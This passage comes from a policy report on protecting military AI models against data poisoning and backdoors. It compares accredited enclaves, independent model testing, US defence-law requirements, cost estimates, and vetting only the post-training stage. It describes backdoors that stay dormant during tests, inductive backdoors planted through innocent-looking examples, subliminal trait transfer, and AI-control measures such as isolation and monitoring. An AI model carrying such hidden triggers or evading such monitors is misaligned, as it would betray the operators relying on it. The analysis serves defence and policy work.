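In the University of Southampton blog post *Why Data Provenance will Define the Next Phase of AI Governance*, Sackley points out that Britain has no standard or certificate for a trusted training dataset. Separate bodies lead on AI safety, handle cybersecurity and fund data infrastructure, but none is responsible for the integrity of training data. An enclave would need such a standard because inspectors can't approve a corpus until someone has defined what is acceptable.

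The rules for buildings and staff in the Institute for Progress's Special Compute Zones come closest to those of an enclave, but the developer chooses the training data.

The main weakness of an enclave is that it depends on its host company. IBM left chipmaking and GlobalFoundries stopped at 12 nm, and the Pentagon could not prevent either decision. An AI developer could likewise run short of money or fall behind its rivals. Accrediting two developers would help but would roughly double the cost of inspection. There would be several to choose from, since the Pentagon signed agreements in May 2026 with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to deploy AI on its classified networks. Some of the eight, however, mainly supply chips or computing.

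### Evidence-based checks on any developer's model

Under the last arrangement, the government would accept a model from any developer after examining the model and its training records. Part of this already exists, as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department, tests models under voluntary agreements. In May 2026 it announced expanded agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in addition to its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic (Hatheway, 2026, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*).

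Hatheway doubts that this testing is independent, partly because CAISI calls itself the industry's "primary point of contact" in government. The testing also concentrates on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, so it measures what a model can do for a malicious user rather than whether someone has tampered with the model.

FAS's *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a laboratory that would give the Commerce Department many more inspectors. The laboratory would evaluate models that companies had already trained, including by looking for backdoors and measuring how easily models can be poisoned. It would train only small models of its own, so the proposal covers the testing done by a trusted foundry but not the production of frontier models. FAS suggests starting with dozens of staff and a budget of a few tens of millions of dollars a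 year. For the full version, it points to the Software Engineering Institute, a defence research centre with about 700 staff and $130 million a year.

How much the inspectors could learn depends on their access. Banerjee and Aarne think that testing a model only by questioning it is inadequate for national security, because a backdoor can stay dormant during the tests. They want inspectors to examine the weights and training data too. A company may refuse to hand over either, especially to a laboratory whose staff could later join a rival.

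Even full access would miss some backdoors, so Banerjee and Aarne recommend limiting the damage a compromised model can do, which researchers call AI control. This is the AI version of the Pentagon's "zero trust" policy for chips. The buyer gives the model narrow tasks, isolates it from other systems, and watches its reasoning and actions.

They also suggest buying from several developers and using each model to check the others' work. This should help against an insider, who can normally access only one company's model. It would help less against poisoned web pages, because rival developers collect many of the same pages and their models could all learn the same backdoor.

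### What American rules require

American law requires the Pentagon to plan for poisoned data but leaves officials to write most of the rules. The main provision is U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), part of the annual National Defense Authorization Act. It requires a security framework for the AI systems the Pentagon acquires, including their weights and the data used to develop them. The framework must cover insider threats, tampering and supply chain risks such as data poisoning. Its strictest level must protect a model about as well as the government protects its national security systems.

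The Pentagon must then change its purchasing rules to require contractors to follow the framework. That could provide a legal basis for an accredited enclave, but the section does not create an accreditation scheme or specify which sources of training data are acceptable. It also requires the Pentagon to weigh any security gain against the resulting slowdown in AI development. Congress asked for a progress update by 16 June 2026 but set no deadline for finishing the framework.

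Two other sections of the act cover policy and guidance:

- *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gave the Pentagon 180 days to adopt a department-wide AI security policy covering model tampering and supply chain attacks. A report on gaps in its defences was due by 31 August 2026.
- *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025) tells the NSA to write guidance on protecting AI from theft or sabotage by other states.

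Sherman notes that the NSA and its partners published guidance on AI data security in May 2025. Such guidance does not bind developers.

According to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), the act also bans the government from using certain foreign AI products, such as DeepSeek. The ban resembles the ownership rule for accredited chip suppliers. It excludes models made by an adversary, but not American models trained on text an adversary has written.

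Other instructions push the Pentagon to move faster. In a January 2026 strategy memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In June a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon and intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing so they could quickly adopt the most advanced models from several companies. Under another section of the act, a Pentagon team has until June 2027 to write a standard method for assessing AI models, and the department has until January 2028 to finish assessing its major systems. Basumallik and colleagues worry that this timetable is too slow to keep up with AI.

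Enforcing strict rules may also be difficult. Congress told the Pentagon to build on its existing cybersecurity certification for contractors where it could. But the Pentagon has halted the next phase of its compliance programme, probably in part because companies struggled to meet the existing standards, according to Law360's *DOD's Cybersecurity Program Halt Reveals Compliance Gaps*.

Recent purchasing guidance has had other priorities. On 1 October 2026, the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, issued an AI contract rule for immediate use (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Later that month, the Pentagon told its buyers how to carry out presidential directives on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). Banerjee and Aarne consider political slant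 the least worrying form of tampering, because evaluators can find it by asking a model the same sensitive questions many times.

A bill by Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand, still only a proposal as of October 2026, would place stronger duties on companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more. They would have to report who has access to their weights and training, and disclose any sabotage of their data or models. They would also have to report national security incidents, such as stolen weights, within 72 hours and confirm every 90 days that their information was still accurate. The Pentagon would learn much more about its suppliers, but it could still buy a model trained on unvetted data.

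### What each arrangement would cost

Nobody has published a cost estimate for a trusted frontier model, so any figure depends on assumptions. An estimate would naturally start with the training run. FAS says creating an industry-scale model can cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, but the largest current models probably cost more.

Banerjee and Aarne describe a hypothetical frontier model with 5 trillion parameters, trained on 100 trillion tokens. Suppose that it uses only a tenth of its parameters for each token, a common way to save computing. The usual formula, 6 × parameters × tokens, then gives

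6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × 10¹⁴ = 3 × 10²⁶ operations

The frontier run would need about 45 times as much computing as the larger Apertus model. The Apertus estimate of 90 days on 4,096 processors is about 8.8 million processor-hours. At the same efficiency, the frontier run would take nearly 400 million processor-hours, which would cost about $800 million at $2 each. A model that used all its parameters for every token would cost ten times as much.

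The other assumptions are as follows.

- **Development:** Experiments, failed runs and later training cost twice as much as the final run, or $1.6 billion. A staff of 500 costs $1 million per person, or $500 million.
- **Security:** Protection adds 10%, 25% or 50% to the cost of the final run. The low figure is close to the smallest slowdowns measured for secure processors in a single server. The others allow for guards, isolated networks and slower work.
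- **Data:** Licences cost $200 million, $1 billion or $3 billion. The low figure is about what Reddit's licences were worth in total, and the high one would buy a million books at $3,000 each.
- **Auditing:** The government pays 50, 200 or 500 inspectors $300,000 each and repeats 1%, 5% or 20% of the final run to check the records.
- **Sharing:** If the model is also a commercial product, the government pays a tenth of the cost of developing and training it, plus all the extra costs of security, data and auditing.

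| Cost of one model, in billions of dollars | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final run, development and staff | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Security | 0.08 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Data licences | 0.2 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Auditing | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| **Total for a separate government run** | **3.2** | **4.2** | **6.6** |
| **Total for a share of a commercial run** | **0.6** | **1.6** | **4.0** |

Sharing saves $2.6 billion in every case, because other customers pay for most of the model. The saving disappears if the vetted data make the model unattractive to them. The government's share of the cost may also be more than a tenth, since a developer could charge more if it knew the government had few alternatives.

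At book prices, security and auditing cost much less than the data. In the chip programme, too, accreditation cost much less than access to a modern plant. The $3 billion for a million books would buy only about 100 billion tokens, a thousandth of the assumed 100 trillion, and buying the whole corpus at that price would cost $3 trillion. A trusted regime would therefore have to find much cheaper text, train on much less text, or keep using some of the open web.

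A government that insisted on owning the machines would also need a lot of money upfront. Finishing the run in 90 days would take about 180,000 processors. If each used 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, the site would need about a quarter of a gigawatt. At the price Nvidia's chief executive gave for AI data centres, the site would cost $13 billion to $15 billion, though newer processors do more work for the same power, so they would lower the cost. El Capitan, the US government's nuclear weapons supercomputer, could do the run in about a year if it did no other work and its 44,000 processors were as fast as those in the Apertus estimate.

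Evidence-based checks would cost the least. If the testing laboratory had the Software Engineering Institute's budget, the government would pay about $130 million a year plus the normal price of using the models. It could spread the laboratory's cost over every model the laboratory examined.

### The price of delay

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by time horizon. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. In November 2026 METR reported that the horizon on its tasks, which are mostly software work, was doubling about every 3.6 months. If that trend continues and a trusted model follows the same path *m* months late, its horizon at any moment is shorter than the best model's by a factor of

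2^(*m*/3.6)

METR found that public models could reach up to 27 hours on its newer tasks, which gives the following results.

| Lag behind the best public model | Horizon divided by | Horizon when the best model reaches 27 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks | 1.1 | 24 hours |
| 3 months | 1.8 | 15 hours |
| 6 months | 3.2 | 8.5 hours |
| 12 months | 10 | 2.7 hours |
| 18 months | 32 | 50 minutes |

A steady lag keeps the ratio the same, but the difference in hours doubles every 3.6 months, as the horizon does. If progress slowed and the horizon doubled once a year, a six-month lag would divide it by only 1.4.

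The effect of a shorter horizon on usefulness also depends on the task. A model with an 8.5-hour horizon can still summarise a report or fix a small bug, and an analyst might not notice the difference. The loss would be greatest for long projects, such as searching a large code base for weaknesses and repairing them.

To compare delay with the other costs, suppose the best model would do work worth $4 billion a year for the military, and a model six months behind could not do a third of that work. The lag would then cost about $1.3 billion a year, as much as security, data and auditing together in the middle estimate. The $4 billion and the one-third are only illustrations, but they show how delay could make a regime a bad bargain even if its other costs look affordable.

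In an enclave, secure processors that slowed a 90-day training run by 10% to 24% would delay the model by 9 to 22 days. Approving the data could take much longer for the first model, but inspectors could approve most of the corpus before training began, and the developer could reuse it for the next model. A lag of one to three months seems possible if the developer stays near the frontier and the restricted data do not weaken its model. The second condition is doubtful, given the Comma models' trouble with everyday common sense.

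A government facility would start further behind. FAS says it takes roughly 12 to 18 months to set up a research centre of the kind it proposes, not including the time needed to develop a competitive training method. The setup delay happens only once, but the facility would then have to advance faster than the companies to catch up.

Checks on a finished model need not cause much delay, because CAISI or a similar body could begin testing before release. But checking can easily fall behind. The Pentagon's timetable allows about two years from the passage of the defence act to the deadline for assessing major systems, or almost seven doublings at METR's rate. If accrediting an AI enclave took five years, as it took the Malta chip plant to go from available to fully trusted, a model waiting for approval would be useless by the time it was approved. Inspectors would have to accredit the site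 and its procedures, then let new models through quickly.

### Vetting only the later training

A cheaper option is to take a commercial base model, which has been pretrained but not yet trained to behave as an assistant, and vet everything done to it afterwards. The government would record a hash of its weights and copy the weights to a secure cluster. Cleared staff would write the example conversations, rate the answers and build the reinforcement learning tasks. The Pentagon applies the same principle when it uses blank programmable chips.

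Vetting works better at this stage because the datasets are far smaller than a web corpus and come mostly from companies or people inspectors can identify. Banerjee and Aarne also suspect that developers currently check this data less carefully than web text because they underestimate the threat from insiders. A government that produced its own data would not depend on the developer's vendors or its users' ratings.

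The total cost would be about $700 million, less than half the middle estimate for a fully vetted enclave. This assumes that later training takes a quarter as much computing as the final run, or $200 million, and that security adds 25%, or $50 million. A million examples at $100 each would add $100 million, auditing another $50 million, and the same share of the commercial model's cost $290 million. The government could repeat the process whenever a better base model appeared, so the lag might be only a month or two.

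Getting the base model may be harder than paying for it. Leading developers keep their weights secret, so the government would have to persuade one of them either to install a copy in the secure cluster or to run the vetted training itself. The government could instead use a model whose weights anyone can download. The best of these are Chinese. By Raschka's count, the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind the leading closed models when it came out. At METR's growth rate, that lag alone would cut the time horizon to about a third.

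The largest remaining risk is poisoning during pretraining. Banerjee and Aarne are unsure how often it survives later training, and experimental results are mixed. Most of the attacks by Zhang and colleagues survived, as did the agent backdoors that Hu and colleagues planted. Souly and colleagues almost eliminated one backdoor, but they knew what to train against, which the government would not know.

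An insider at the original developer could also have altered the base model before its release, and the recorded hash would not reveal this.

Even the vetted data could carry an attack. Banerjee and Aarne describe inductive backdoors, in which a model learns both a trigger and the harmful response by generalising from examples that contain neither. A dishonest annotator could write such examples, and a reviewer would find nothing suspicious in them. If the staff let the base model write some of the examples to save money, subliminal learning could also pass a hidden trait to the finished model.

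The narrower option therefore suits uses where the government can contain the remaining risk. An assistant that drafts reports for analysts to check could reasonably run on such a model. An agent that controls military networks would also need limits on its permissions and a separate check on every command, because a single command could do the damage.
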